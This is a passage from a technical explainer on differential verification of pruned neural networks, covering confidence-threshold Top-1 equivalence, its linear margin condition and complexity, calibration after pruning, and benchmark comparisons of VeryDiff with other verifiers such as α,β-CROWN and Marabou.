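The threshold δ determines which inputs a proof covers. A proof for δ = 0.9 holds for every input that meets the threshold, so 0.9 is not the statistical confidence in the proof.

The idea comes from work on single networks. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) required that a small change to an input never alter the predicted class if the network classified the original input with high confidence. Without the confidence condition, only a network that gives every input the same class could satisfy the requirement everywhere, because any decision boundary has inputs of different classes right next to each other.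 The later adaptation of differential zonotopes by Athavale and colleagues also targets the property with the confidence condition.

At f1's decision boundary, the two largest outputs are equal, so neither class can have a score above 0.5. Any confidence threshold above 0.5 therefore excludes the boundary and a strip on either side of it from the equivalence claim. The small boundary shifts that pruning causes can fall within that strip.

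### From confidence to margin

Softmax contains exponentials, which a linear program (LP) can't handle. Teuber and colleagues replace the confidence condition with a linear one. Suppose that class i has a score of at least δ. Multiplying by the denominator and collecting the terms in e^(zi) gives

(1 − δ)e^(zi) ≥ δ × (the sum of e^(zj) over all rivals j).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if the sum is cut down to a single rival j. Dividing by (1 − δ)e^(zj) and taking logarithms then gives

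zi − zj ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The right-hand side is the threshold t in the LPs used to check Top-1 equivalence. For δ = 0.9, t is ln 9, or about 2.20. VeryDiff solves the same LPs with this t, and if no maximum is positive, the networks are δ-Top-1 equivalent on the region.

For δ = 0.5, t is 0, and the check is the same as the earlier Top-1 check. If it succeeds, it proves full Top-1 equivalence, including on inputs where f1's confidence is below 0.5, which can happen with three or more classes.

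A positive t makes the difference bound useful. For example, a threshold of δ = 0.574 guarantees that f1's margin is at least 0.3, which offsets the fall of up to 0.3 in the previous section's example.

Two classifiers from the previous section show how much of a region can be verified with a confidence threshold. The reference network f1 outputs r1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and 0.5, and the new network f2 outputs r2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2) and 0.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. They are not Top-1 equivalent, but the differential zonotope bounds the difference between r1 and r2 by 0.1. With t = 0.1, the LP for class 1 covers only points with r1 ≥ 0.6, so r2 is at least 0.5. The LP for class 2 covers only points with r1 ≤ 0.4, so r2 is at most 0.5. Both succeed without any splitting.

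This margin corresponds to δ ≈ 0.525, and f1 reaches it on 92.5% of the square. No smaller threshold would work, because at (−0.4, −1) f1 has a margin of exactly 0.1 while f2's outputs are tied, and just beyond that point the networks disagree. With the naive difference, the proof needs t = 1.05, or δ ≈ 0.741, which f1 reaches on only 2.5% of the square.

Raising the threshold δ only removes inputs from the claim, so a proof for one value also holds for every higher value. An owner can therefore use binary search to find the lowest threshold for which the verifier can prove the claim. Athavale and colleagues did this for a network that rates credit applicants. Their search took 45 seconds and found a threshold of 0.75, to the nearest 0.05, above which the network was robust.

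### What an ε proof already implies

An ε equivalence proof also establishes agreement above a certain confidence, because it preserves the class wherever f1's margin is at least 2ε. Confidence of at least δ guarantees this margin if ln(δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 2ε, which means

δ ≥ 1/(1 + e^(−2ε)).

For ε = 0.05, the lowest such threshold is about 0.525, and for ε = 1 it is about 0.881. If the tolerance applies to the outputs before softmax, every ε proof with the tolerance of 1.0 used for digit recognition also guarantees that both networks predict the same digit wherever the original network's confidence is at least 0.881.

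The formula also gives the largest tolerance that a desired threshold allows. ε equivalence with a tolerance of up to about 1.1 guarantees agreement at δ = 0.9, and a tolerance of up to about 2.3 guarantees it at δ = 0.99. Since the ε check needs no LPs, an owner could try it first and solve the LPs only if it fails.

The LPs can prove equivalence at lower thresholds than the formula, which allows for two outputs moving by the full ε in opposite directions. In the example above, the first output changes by at most 0.1 and the second doesn't change at all. The formula with ε = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.550, but the LPs prove equivalence at 0.525.

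The converse is false. For example, the first section's classifier with doubled outputs is δ-Top-1 equivalent to its original for every δ, but not ε-equivalent to it for any small ε.

### What the linear condition lets through

The linear condition compares the predicted class with one other class at a time, while softmax sums over all classes. With more than two classes, some outputs therefore satisfy the condition even though their confidence is below δ.

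Take ten classes and δ = 0.9, and suppose that all nine rivals lie exactly ln 9 below the predicted class. Each rival's exponential is then one ninth of the predicted class's exponential. The nine rivals together equal it, so the confidence is only 0.5. For n classes, the lowest confidence that satisfies the condition is

δ / (δ(2 − n) + n − 1).

| Threshold δ | Required margin t | Lowest confidence admitted, 2 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes |
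|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.917 |
| 1 − 10^−7 | 16.12 | 1 − 10^−7 | 1 − 4 × 10^−7 | 1 − 9 × 10^−7 |

The condition is exact for two classes, and its error disappears as δ approaches 1. It can be very loose when there are many classes. For example, with 1,000 classes and δ = 0.9, it admits outputs with confidence below 0.01.

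This error can't lead to a false proof. Every output with a confidence of at least δ satisfies the linear condition, so the LPs include every output that the claim covers. A successful proof also covers some inputs below the threshold.

However, the error can make a true claim unprovable. Suppose two ten-class networks disagree on an input where f1's confidence is 0.6 and its margins all exceed 2.20. The claim for δ = 0.9 doesn't cover this input, but the LP does, so the LP's maximum stays positive however finely VeryDiff splits the region. When VeryDiff tests the input, the disagreement doesn't count as a counterexample.

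In 62 of the 1,600 queries in the collider experiments, where the networks have five classes, VeryDiff first found a disagreement at which f1's confidence was actually below δ. Further search found a genuine counterexample in 52 of these queries and only spurious ones in the other 10.

Adding linear constraints would tighten the condition. Because the exponential function is convex, a confidence of at least δ also implies that the predicted class lies at least t + ln(n − 1) above its rivals on average. This rules out all nine rivals lying 2.20 below the predicted class. But eight can still lie 2.20 below it if the ninth is far lower, so for ten classes the lowest confidence the condition admits only rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

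#### The earlier approximation

Athavale and colleagues approximated the softmax function. They rewrote a class's score as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the class's output minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' outputs. They then replaced the logarithm with an expression based on the largest of those other outputs, replaced the sigmoid with 35 straight line segments, and gave the result to Marabou.

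To keep the method sound, they lower the confidence threshold by the largest possible error,

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2v,

where v is the error of the straight segments, 0.005 in their implementation. The first term is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, even a threshold close to 1 would fall below 0.5, and their soundness theorem doesn't apply there. They describe the method as limited to networks with two to five outputs.

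One of their fairness checks shows what the error means in practice. They asked whether changing only a defendant's ethnicity could change a confident prediction by a three-class network that predicts reoffending. They proved that it couldn't for confidence above 0.999. At a lower threshold, Marabou found a counterexample, and running the real network on it gave a confidence of 0.969. The network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969, but the method couldn't determine whether it is fair at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

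Teuber and colleagues prove that the largest error of their condition over all thresholds equals the older bound with v = 0. Their condition is therefore always more precise, especially at high thresholds. For ten classes, its error is 0.40 at δ = 0.9 and 0.07 at δ = 0.99, while the older error is at least 0.5 at both. They acknowledge that a finer analysis of the older method could treat its two sources of error separately, but the method's precision still wouldn't improve as δ rises. Their linear condition is also simpler to use because it adds no pieces for the verifier to split on.

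### Complexity

Deciding δ-Top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, so restricting the claim to confident inputs doesn't make the worst case easy. The proof reuses the construction for Top-1 equivalence, in which f2 predicts class 2 exactly when the input solves a given constraint problem. It changes only f1, so that f1's first output exceeds its second by t and its confidence is exactly δ on every input. Every input therefore meets the confidence threshold, so a violation exists if and only if the constraint problem has a solution.

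Teuber and colleagues don't show that the problem also belongs to coNP. For Top-1 equivalence, a list of which ReLUs are on and off was enough to confirm a violation, because LPs could check the remaining conditions. With a confidence threshold, the check must also establish that f1's confidence reaches δ, and an LP can't express softmax exactly.

If an owner specifies a minimum margin instead of a minimum confidence, the condition on f1 becomes linear, so the old certificate works again and the problem is coNP-complete. However, a margin of 2.20 has no obvious meaning to a user, whereas a confidence of 0.9 at least looks like a probability.

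### When the guarantee is empty

If f1's confidence never reaches δ in the region, every f2 is δ-Top-1 equivalent to it. Suppose f1 outputs r1 + 0.2 and 0, with r1 as before. Its margin is at most 2.2, so its confidence never exceeds about 0.900. For δ = 0.95, t is 2.94, so the constraints of both LPs have no solution. The verifier then reports a proof at once, even if f2's weights are random.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can satisfy such properties vacuously, but they argue that an accurate but unsure network is undesirable anyway because its confidence is miscalibrated. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Both groups, Athavale and colleagues and Teuber and colleagues, point to research on training and adjusting networks to achieve this.

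This reply is reasonable for accurate networks, but calibration makes a less accurate network less confident. The collider network with four hidden layers classifies about 75% of the jets correctly, so if it is calibrated, its average confidence on similar data is also about 0.75. Since the confidence of a five-class network can't fall below 0.2, at most about 70% of the jets can then have a confidence of at least 0.99, and the actual share may be much smaller. A proof for δ = 0.99 would not cover the remaining jets.

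The proof doesn't establish how many inputs it covers, so the owner has to measure this separately, for instance by counting the test inputs in the region on which f1 reaches δ. That count also limits how much the overall accuracy can change. If the proof covers 80% of the test inputs, f1 and f2 can only differ on the other 20%, so their test accuracies differ by at most 20 percentage points.

### Confident mistakes

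δ-Top-1 equivalence requires f2 to repeat f1's confident mistakes, just as plain Top-1 equivalence requires it to repeat all of them. The threshold can make the result sound more reassuring than it is.

Teuber and colleagues treat f1 as trusted, including its confidence scores. This is a stronger assumption than trusting only its predicted classes. Accuracy tests only check whether the class is right, so the owner needs to test calibration separately before relying on the threshold.

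Calibration limits confident mistakes but doesn't remove them. Even a perfectly calibrated network may be wrong on up to 10% of the inputs it classifies with a confidence of at least 0.9. The proof implies that f2 makes all of the same errors as f1 on these inputs, and that it has the same accuracy as f1 on the confident test inputs in the region.

Calibration also holds only on average over data like the test set, whereas the proof covers every input in a box. A ReLU network becomes affine far enough out along any straight line. Its margins there usually grow without limit, so its confidence approaches 1. A large box can contain such inputs, and high confidence on them is weak evidence that the prediction is right. They can also make the proof harder, because f1 and f2 must agree on them.

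Temperature scaling, which divides all outputs by a number T before applying softmax, changes the set of inputs above δ. If an owner finds that f1 is overconfident and chooses T = 2, a calibrated confidence of 0.9 requires a margin of at least 4.39 in the original outputs instead of 2.20. The verifier can keep the original network's outputs and multiply t by T. A proof made with the uncalibrated scores at δ = 0.9 remains valid and covers more inputs, but the 0.9 score is too high an estimate of how often f1 is right on them.

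### The new network's confidence

The guarantee covers inputs where f1 is confident, but not those where only f2 is. For example, a proof for δ = 0.9 remains valid even if f2 predicts another class with a confidence of 0.99 on an input where f1's confidence is 0.6.

Once f2 has replaced f1, the system computes only f2's confidence, but the guarantee depends on f1's, so a user can't tell from f2's answer whether the proof covers it. Running f1 as well would provide its confidence, but would defeat the purpose of installing a smaller network.

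Running the verifier again with the two networks exchanged can close this gap. If it succeeds, f1 agrees with f2 wherever f2's confidence is at least δ, a condition the user can check immediately. An ε proof covers both directions at once because its limit on the change in the margins is symmetric.

Neither direction of δ-Top-1 equivalence guarantees that f2 is calibrated. An f2 that agrees with f1 on every confident input may still give a much higher or lower confidence score than f1, and recent studies of larger models suggest that pruning can cause this. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing more attention layers from Mistral and Llama language models increased the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It attributes this to small changes in the outputs, which can shift the confidence without changing the predicted answer.

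Recalibrating f1 doesn't automatically fix f2's calibration. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images after discarding part of the image data, rather than weights. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, reusing the unpruned model's temperature left the pruning method FastV with an error of 0.178 and raised the error of two other methods from below 0.01 to about 0.04. With a new temperature fitted to each pruned model, every error was 0.07 or less.

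However, refitting the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't help the model tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the same experiment, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 80.1% of the time in the unpruned model and 67.4% of the time with FastV, and refitting changed neither figure. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) likewise argues that one temperature can't restore distinctions between classes that a pruned model no longer represents. It compares versions of a language model pruned to 50% sparsity, using sets of labels chosen to contain the correct one about 90% of the time. All the versions met this target, but some needed larger sets than others.

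These studies concern language models and models that process images and text, so they are only indirect evidence about small ReLU classifiers. None of their findings undermines a δ-Top-1 proof, which uses f1's confidence from before pruning. But they give an owner reason to measure f2's calibration separately if anyone will read its scores as probabilities.

An ε proof limits how far those scores can move. If no output changes by more than ε, the odds of each class (its score divided by 1 minus its score) change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With ε = 0.05, a score of 0.9 in f1 stays between 0.891 and 0.909 in f2. With ε = 1, it can be anywhere between 0.549 and 0.985, a range too wide to preserve calibration.

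### Successive updates

Unlike plain Top-1 agreement, δ-Top-1 equivalence doesn't carry over from one update to the next. Suppose that an owner prunes f1 to obtain f2 and later prunes f2 to obtain f3, proving δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.9 each time. On some input, the margin of class 1 over class 2 might be:

- 3 in f1, which predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.953
- 1 in f2, which predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.731
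- −1 in f3, which predicts class 2

The first proof still holds, because f2 predicts the same class as f1. The second also holds, because f2's confidence is below 0.9, so f3 may predict any class. Yet f3 predicts a different class from f1 on an input where f1's confidence was well above the threshold. Repeated pruning could lower the confidence at each step, so the requirement would gradually cover fewer inputs without any single proof failing.

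As with ε equivalence, the simplest remedy is to compare every new version with f1. This also keeps the original, tested network as the source of the confidence scores, so a loss of calibration in f2 doesn't affect the next claim. But the weight differences from f1 may grow with each update, which loosens the difference bounds and makes the proof harder.

Another remedy is to combine the two kinds of proof. If f1 and f2 are ε-equivalent, and f3 is δ-Top-1 equivalent to f2, then f3 agrees with f1 wherever f1's confidence is at least δ′, where

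ln(δ′/(1 − δ′)) = ln(δ/(1 − δ)) + 2ε.

The extra 2ε ensures that f2 still has confidence of at least δ in the same class, so the second proof applies. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the threshold for the combined guarantee is about 0.961. Each further ε-equivalent version in the chain adds another 2ε to the right-hand side, so the threshold rises and the guarantee covers fewer inputs.

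## How does the method perform against other verifiers?

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with five other verifiers on networks from three tasks, and VeryDiff proved more claims than any of the other verifiers. They also ran a version of VeryDiff that uses the naive difference, to measure what the differential zonotope contributes. On two of the three tasks, that version proved almost as many claims as the full version, so VeryDiff's lead there comes mostly from other parts of the tool.

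### The test networks

A query consists of a pair of networks, an input region and a property to prove. The main sets of queries are:

| Benchmark | Inputs, outputs | Hidden layers | Change to the network | Property | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | 5, 5 | 50 neurons each | 5–30% of neurons removed | ε = 0.05 | 306 |
| MNIST, pruned | 784, 10 | 2 × 100 | 5% of neurons removed | ε = 1.0 | 701 |
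| MNIST, retrained | 784, 10 | four pruned networks | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retraining | ε = 1.0 | 3,200 |
| LHC | 16, 5 | 2 × 20, 2 × 40, 2 × 80 or 4 × 20 | 10–50% of neurons removed, then up to one pass of training | δ-Top-1 | 1,600 |
| Rice, pruned | 7, 2 | 2 × 20, 2 × 40, 2 × 80 or 4 × 40 | 10–50% of neurons removed | δ-Top-1 | 640 |
| Rice, retrained | 7, 2 | as above | 10–90% of neurons removed, then five passes of training | δ-Top-1 | 1,152 |

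The 45 ACAS networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft, and the MNIST networks recognise handwritten digits. For both tasks, Teuber and colleagues took pruned networks from the evaluation of an earlier tool, VeriPrune, and input regions from older papers. They made the retrained MNIST networks themselves to test whether differential verification still works after further training has changed all the remaining weights.

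They also trained the collider (LHC) and rice networks. The rice networks distinguish two varieties of rice using seven measurements from an image of a grain, such as its perimeter. The original networks classify about 93% of grains correctly, and retraining restored accuracy to 92 to 93% even after pruning removed 90% of the neurons. The collider networks recovered less well, and 17 of the 40 pruned versions have an accuracy below 60%, which is too low for practical use.

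For the ACAS networks and the pruned MNIST networks, Teuber and colleagues dropped every query in which the two networks' outputs already differ by more than ε at the centre of the region. VeriPrune's evaluation used three pairs of MNIST networks, the largest with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. With 100 reference images and eight regions per image, these pairs give 2,400 queries, but only 701 remain, all for the smallest pair. Removing 5% of the neurons without retraining had apparently changed the outputs of the two larger networks by more than ε in every case. The main MNIST comparison therefore covers only one pair of networks, with 200 hidden neurons before pruning.

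All runs used a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. Each tool ran on a single CPU thread and had two minutes per query, or ten minutes for δ-Top-1 equivalence.

### The rival tools

Two of the rivals are dedicated equivalence verifiers that don't track differences between neurons:

- **MILPEquiv**, the tool of Kleine Büning and colleagues, writes both networks as one mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each ReLU that may be off or on. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches for a violation.
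- **NNEquiv**, the tool from *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, propagates star sets and splits on the signs of ReLU inputs.

Two others are general verifiers for single networks, which received each pair as a product network:

- **Marabou** combines a solver for linear constraints with case splits on ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues chose it as the fastest verifier without a graphics processor (GPU) in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.
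- **α,β-CROWN** was the fastest verifier overall in that edition. It encloses each neuron between linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten the result, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It also came first in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report.

The fifth rival is **NeuroDiff**, the older differential verifier based on symbolic intervals.

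Teuber and colleagues left ReluDiff out of their comparison because NeuroDiff outperforms it. They also left out VeriPrune, whose available program is identical to ReluDiff's. They didn't run Habeeb and Prabhakar's method separately because it relies on product networks and α,β-CROWN, a combination they already tested.

Some of VeryDiff's developers also helped write MILPEquiv and NNEquiv, so they probably ran these two tools competently. The general verifiers needed more adaptation. For example, α,β-CROWN doesn't directly accept the output conditions required for δ-Top-1 equivalence, so the researchers appended an affine layer that computes them. For a network with five classes, this layer has 25 outputs.

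### Claims proved and counterexamples found

The last column gives the median speedup over the queries that both tools solved. Speedup is the other verifier's running time divided by VeryDiff's.

| Queries | Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Median speedup of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS, ε (306) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
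| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 |
| MNIST, pruned, ε (701) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 516.9 (unreliable) |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| ACAS, NeuroDiff's property (338) | VeryDiff | 169 | 161 | |
| | NeuroDiff | 121 | 79 | 43.1 |
| MNIST, NeuroDiff's property (1,089) | VeryDiff | 457 | 242 | |
| | NeuroDiff | 410 | 48 | 4.5 |
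| LHC, δ-Top-1 (1,600) | VeryDiff | 77 | not compared | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 18 | not compared | 324.5 |

VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 queries on the ACAS networks, compared with 271 for α,β-CROWN and 19 for MILPEquiv. Unlike VeryDiff, some of the other verifiers are guaranteed to reach an answer given unlimited time, but that guarantee did not help them under a two-minute limit.

#### MNIST

VeryDiff proved twice as many MNIST claims as α,β-CROWN. The gap was widest on large regions, where the other tools almost always ran out of time. MILPEquiv is missing from the table because it timed out so often that the researchers stopped testing it after 400 queries. It had proved 7 of them and refuted 28.

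VeryDiff found fewer MNIST counterexamples (62) than α,β-CROWN (110) or NNEquiv (103). Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN benefits from its attack methods, which search for a violating input before the proof begins. VeryDiff only tests a few candidate inputs in each box. In at least 48 cases, it therefore used its full two minutes trying to prove a false claim.

An owner can avoid much of this waste by running a separate attack first and using VeryDiff only if the attack fails. The counterexamples show that at least 110 of the 701 claims are false, so at most 591 can be true, and VeryDiff proved at least 59% of the true ones.

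#### NeuroDiff

NeuroDiff's program checks only whether one chosen output, usually that of the predicted class, stays within ε, which is a weaker property than ordinary ε equivalence. Its rule for splitting the region is also designed for this property. Teuber and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the rule to all outputs, so they made VeryDiff check the weaker property. The MNIST set has 1,089 queries here, from all three pairs of networks, because fewer queries fail at the centre of the region under this property.

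The comparison with NeuroDiff is the only one between two differential methods. VeryDiff's lead in MNIST proofs is much smaller here, at 11%, and its lead on the ACAS networks is 40%. The tools also differ in their splitting rules and code, so the lead can't be credited to zonotopes alone. VeryDiff also found five times as many MNIST counterexamples as NeuroDiff, although α,β-CROWN found more than VeryDiff in the other comparison.

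#### The collider networks

The researchers found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries on the collider networks, leaving 173 claims that could be true. VeryDiff proved 77 of these (45%), while α,β-CROWN proved 10%. Teuber and colleagues compared only proofs here because α,β-CROWN's attacks had already performed better.

α,β-CROWN proved a claim for only 10 of the 40 pruned networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower confidence threshold, which is a stronger result. For the other three, both tools got no further than δ = 1 − 10^−7. A guarantee at that threshold may cover very few inputs.

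The queries also overlap, because a proof for δ = 0.9 implies the claims for the six higher thresholds in the test. One network and one region can therefore account for seven of the 77 proofs. Some proofs at very high thresholds may also hold only because no input in the region reaches that confidence. The count of 77 is a fair way to rank the two tools, since both faced the same queries, but it is a poor measure of how often an owner could expect a useful guarantee.

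Networks that pruning has made inaccurate matter less for this ranking because a confident disagreement is usually easy to find, and the query then no longer counts in the comparison of proofs.

### How reliable are the speedups?

The speedups are less trustworthy than the numbers of proofs. Teuber and colleagues themselves warn about the median MNIST speedup of 516.9 over α,β-CROWN. With its recommended settings, that tool spends 80% of its time tightening the bounds on individual neurons, even when a query would be easy without this step, so the speedup may mostly reflect those settings.

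Some medians also come from few queries. MILPEquiv's median of 7,224.8 comes from at most 19 ACAS queries, the only ones it settled. The LHC median of 324.5 comes from at most 18 proofs, all for claims easy enough for α,β-CROWN to prove. NNEquiv proved nothing on the MNIST networks, so its median of 12.6 covers only the search for counterexamples.

Start-up time may inflate the ratios further. Kaulen and colleagues measured how long each tool in VNN-COMP 2025 took on trivial problems, and α,β-CROWN needed about six seconds. VeryDiff's largest speedup over α,β-CROWN on the ACAS networks was 1,954, so with a two-minute limit VeryDiff took at most 0.06 seconds on that query. If the timings include a six-second delay, the delay alone would produce a speedup of about 100 on such a query. The delay has little effect on the number of proofs, because it is only 5% of the time limit.

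The restriction to one CPU thread could affect the number of proofs more, because α,β-CROWN is built to process many cases in parallel on a GPU. In VNN-COMP 2025 it ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Teuber and colleagues adapted its recommended settings to a single thread and used the ACAS settings for the collider networks too.

Running every tool on a single thread is a reasonable way to compare how much computation each method needs, but it doesn't show which tool would prove more on a GPU. VeryDiff might also run faster on a GPU, since its main operation is matrix multiplication. CORA, another competitor in 2025, already uses GPUs to propagate batches of zonotopes through single networks.

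α,β-CROWN has also changed since the comparison. Its developers added a method that discards impossible cases earlier, and they report that this cut the running time by more than half on one class of control problems. How much it would help with product networks is unclear, because the loss of precision described earlier remains in every case that the tool can't discard.

### What the differential zonotope contributes

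Comparing VeryDiff with the naive version avoids most of these problems, because both use the same program, settings and hardware, and only the bound on the difference between the two networks changes.

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved with differential zonotope | Proved with naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS, ε | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, pruned, ε | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| MNIST, retrained, ε | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
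| LHC, δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned, δ-Top-1 | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| Rice, retrained, δ-Top-1 | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

On the ACAS networks, the naive version proved 149 claims, well above α,β-CROWN's 121, and the differential zonotope added only one more. On the collider networks, the naive version proved 73 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Differential verification therefore doesn't explain most of VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on these two benchmarks. A likely reason for the lead is that the networks have only 5 and 16 inputs. Splitting the input region works well with so few dimensions, and a zonotope pass through a small network is fast enough to repeat on many of the resulting boxes.

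On the MNIST networks, which have 784 inputs, VeryDiff outperformed α,β-CROWN only when it used the differential zonotope. It proved 352 claims with it and 23 without it, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. Without the differential zonotope, VeryDiff proved nothing on the larger regions.

#### Easy queries and hard ones

For ε equivalence, the differential zonotope gave median speedups of 0.8 on the ACAS networks, 0.9 on the pruned MNIST networks and 5.1 on the retrained ones, where a value below 1 means the typical query became slower. The medians cover only queries that the verifier settled both with and without the differential zonotope, so they exclude most of the proofs for the pruned MNIST networks.

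The MNIST median may also include queries that the researchers dropped from the set. Teuber and colleagues list 1,761 counterexamples with the differential zonotope and 1,720 without it, although the set has only 701 queries. These counts make sense if they include the 1,699 queries dropped because the centre of the region violates the claim. Adding those to the 62 counterexamples in the main comparison gives 1,761. In that case, nearly all the queries behind the median end with the first input that VeryDiff tests, and a speedup of 0.9 only measures the time spent computing one unnecessary differential zonotope. The largest speedup on any query that both versions settled was about 3,000.

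The retrained MNIST networks are a harder test because gradient descent has changed weights throughout the network. The differential zonotope still raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484 and the number of counterexamples from 154 to 310, but about three quarters of the 3,200 queries remained undecided.

#### Which confidence thresholds gain most

The differential zonotope slightly reduced the number of proofs for plain Top-1 equivalence. With a confidence threshold, it helps again, but how much depends on δ.

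Both versions proved the same 70 claims for the collider networks. The version with differential zonotopes proved seven more, at thresholds of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The naive version proved three others, all at 1 − 10^−7, and none at 0.9. Teuber and colleagues report speedups of up to 677 times for δ = 0.99, with smaller gains as δ approaches 1.

In one test, the researchers took a collider network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, removed 10% of the neurons, and trained the rest for one more pass. With the differential zonotope, VeryDiff proved in 300 seconds that the original and pruned networks agree at δ = 0.9. The naive version made four times as many splits but had covered only 19% of the region when it reached the ten-minute limit. It would have needed about 53 minutes in total if the rest of the region was no harder.

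At very high thresholds, the confidence condition already excludes almost all outputs, so the separate analyses are often enough and computing the differential zonotope wastes time. Near 0.5, the property becomes Top-1 equivalence, for which a difference bound rarely helps. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the gain peaks between 0.5 and 0.9, but the experiments can't confirm this because they include no threshold between those values. A peak there would be convenient because a threshold in that range covers many inputs and still excludes the decision boundary.

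#### What larger weight changes do

The rice networks cover a wide range of pruning rates, so Teuber and colleagues used them to test how the speedup depends on the size of the change. They plotted the speedup for each query against the absolute difference between the two networks' weights. Below a difference of 20, the median speedups exceeded 100, and some exceeded 1,000. The differential zonotope worked best for differences below 100, and the speedup shrank beyond that.

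The proof counts follow the same pattern. On the networks that were only pruned, both versions found 199 proofs. The differential zonotope found 37 more that the naive version missed, and the naive version found one that the differential zonotope missed. On the pruned and retrained networks, both found 339, the differential zonotope found 8 more, and the naive version found no others. The two networks in a pair usually differ more in this second set, because retraining changes the weights that pruning left in place and the set also includes pruning rates of up to 90%.

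This is consistent with the affine step, in which larger weight changes add more of the new network's errors to the differential zonotope. An owner who wants a proof therefore has a reason to prune in small steps and retrain briefly, although retraining may be necessary to recover accuracy.

The gain was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, on both the collider and the rice benchmarks. Part of the reason is that pruning affects more layers in the deeper networks, so their weights differ more. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from approximation errors that accumulate from layer to layer, but the experiments don't separate the two causes.

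### Later and independent comparisons

VeryDiff's developers ran all of these experiments and built the collider, rice and retrained MNIST benchmarks. VeryDiff proved the most claims on both the ACAS and pruned MNIST queries. These results are stronger evidence of its lead over other verifiers because the queries come from other groups.

VNN-COMP would be an obvious place for an independent test, because its rules would address most of the doubts about the comparison with α,β-CROWN. The organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost, and each team configures its own tool and chooses between more processors and a GPU. The organisers also measure start-up time and adjust the time limits for it. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

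However, VeryDiff did not compete in 2025, and the competition was not designed for its task. Kaulen and colleagues define a problem as one network, one property and a time limit, and none of the benchmarks they describe tests whether two trained networks agree.

Two of the benchmarks come close to testing equivalence. LinearizeNN tests whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a margin of a simpler, piecewise linear model. This is similar to ε equivalence, but the common query language, VNN-LIB, couldn't express a condition that links outputs to inputs, so the benchmark's creators had to build the comparison into the network with extra connections. Relusplitter rewrites the network in an existing problem into one that computes the same function but is harder to analyse. The tools then check the original property on the rewritten network, but they don't have to prove that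 the two networks are equivalent.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which supports queries about several networks, came out in December 2025, five months after VNN-COMP 2025, according to the *vnn-list* mailing list. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited teams to the next edition in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. A standard format removes one obstacle to an equivalence benchmark, but someone still has to propose such a benchmark and enough tools have to support it. In 2025, a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for it.

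Later papers extend VeryDiff instead of repeating its equivalence experiments. Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe on VeryDiff's code to compare one network's answers on two nearby inputs. They report that the previous method for this task could handle networks with 15 ReLU neurons, while TwoSafe handled networks with up to 500 neurons or with six layers of 50. Their tests include collider networks. The result supports the underlying technique, but it isn't independent, because Teuber co-wrote both papers, and it doesn't show how VeryDiff compares with other equivalence verifiers.

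*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* compares two extensions of VeryDiff that bound the difference between a ReLU network and a polynomial approximation of it. The older extension, ZonoPoly, computes the range of each neuron's input with zonotopes. The newer one can take these ranges from stronger general verifiers. On a digit-recognition network with four layers of 256 neurons, the newer extension proved error bounds that were smaller by factors of 1.21 and 1.23. If the better ranges explain the improvement, VeryDiff could also benefit from general verifiers, because its ReLU steps depend on the range of each neuron too. Teuber and colleagues instead suggest adding differential bounds to a general verifier such as Marabou.

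## Which pairs of networks and which other comparisons can the method handle?

All the new networks in these experiments came from pruning, sometimes with further training. They therefore kept the layers of the original, and most of their neurons still resembled their counterparts. Differential verification relies on these similarities because it requires both networks to have the same number of layers, pairs neurons by position, and gives tight bounds only if paired neurons have similar weights.

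### Pairing neurons by position

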